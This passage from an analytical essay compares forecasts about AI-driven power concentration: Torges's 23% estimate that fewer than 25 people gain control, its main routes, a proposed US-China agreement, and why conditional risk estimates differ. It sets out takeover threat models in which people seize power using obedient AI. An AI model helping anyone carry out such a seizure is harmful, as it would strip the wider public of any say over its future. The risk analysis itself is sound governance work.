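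The plan also wouldn't preserve ordinary people's economic importance. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about institutions that no longer need people would also apply to a world with dozens of AI companies.

Any benefits of a managed multipolar world depend on a deal that the United States and China are far from signing and show little sign of wanting. Before the September 2026 summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought cooperation on its most dangerous risks was possible. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up fits that forecast.

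### How likely a small group is to take control

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment in time, so AI does what the people controlling it intend. A group counts as in control if it can choose civilization's long-term direction and nobody can remove it. Torges leaves out futures in which power becomes concentrated without anyone deliberately seizing it, as in gradual disempowerment.

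Torges gave each route to power a range of probabilities, based on gut estimates and a simple model that also uses gut estimates, and then added the middles of the ranges. Including some less likely routes would raise the total to about 25%. The two largest routes are:

- An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, for example by stealing models, sabotaging rivals or investing on a massive scale. Torges gives this 2–10%.
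- The head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company.

Routes involving a company leader add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's home government would notice its growing power and could stop it. Most of the total comes from routes involving a head of government.

Ten developers in one country give limited protection against a president who can command all ten. Developers in several countries would help more, since no single government controls them. But helping foreign developers catch up could also help an autocracy catch up, a necessary step toward overtaking others. Plan A would presumably make the second route harder, but it might make the first route easier if the agreement broke down.

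Almost every route also depends on one country gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which Torges considers about 70% likely. Somebody who thought a balance among states would probably last might say 35%, and the routes that depend on such an advantage, which make up most of the total, would then contribute half as much. The exception is a route in which the leaders of the most powerful states agree to rule together. A lasting balance between their countries wouldn't prevent this, because they wouldn't have to defeat one another. Plan A requires very close cooperation between the American and Chinese leaders, though public research and foreign inspectors would make a secret bargain harder to carry out.

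### Why the estimates can't be compared directly

Torges's 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, and people disagree greatly about how likely each is. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and that, if it does, alignment has a 50% chance of being solved. The chance that both happen and a small group ends up ruling is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9%. If they gave solved alignment only a 10% chance, the result would be under 2%. They would then seem much less worried about power grabs, even though they still accepted Torges's estimate.

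The 48% for Plan A concerns a different question, whether an agreement would run into serious trouble within ten years of its start. If the agreement broke down, people could still reach a new one or survive the race that followed.

In a 2021 survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett used yet another condition, asking AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely different scenarios were to have been the cause. A researcher who gave war 20% but put the chance of any such catastrophe at 10% would therefore see only a 2% chance of one caused by war. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it mainly records what researchers believed before the current race began.

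None of these estimates compares one developer with many. A comparison would require the same person to estimate the chance of misuse, war, a power grab and loss of control in each case, with the same assumptions about alignment and timing. Barnett and Scher's table comes closest, but it uses ratings such as "high" and "mid", which can't be added into a total risk, and its single developer is the US government. A company or an international project might carry different risks.
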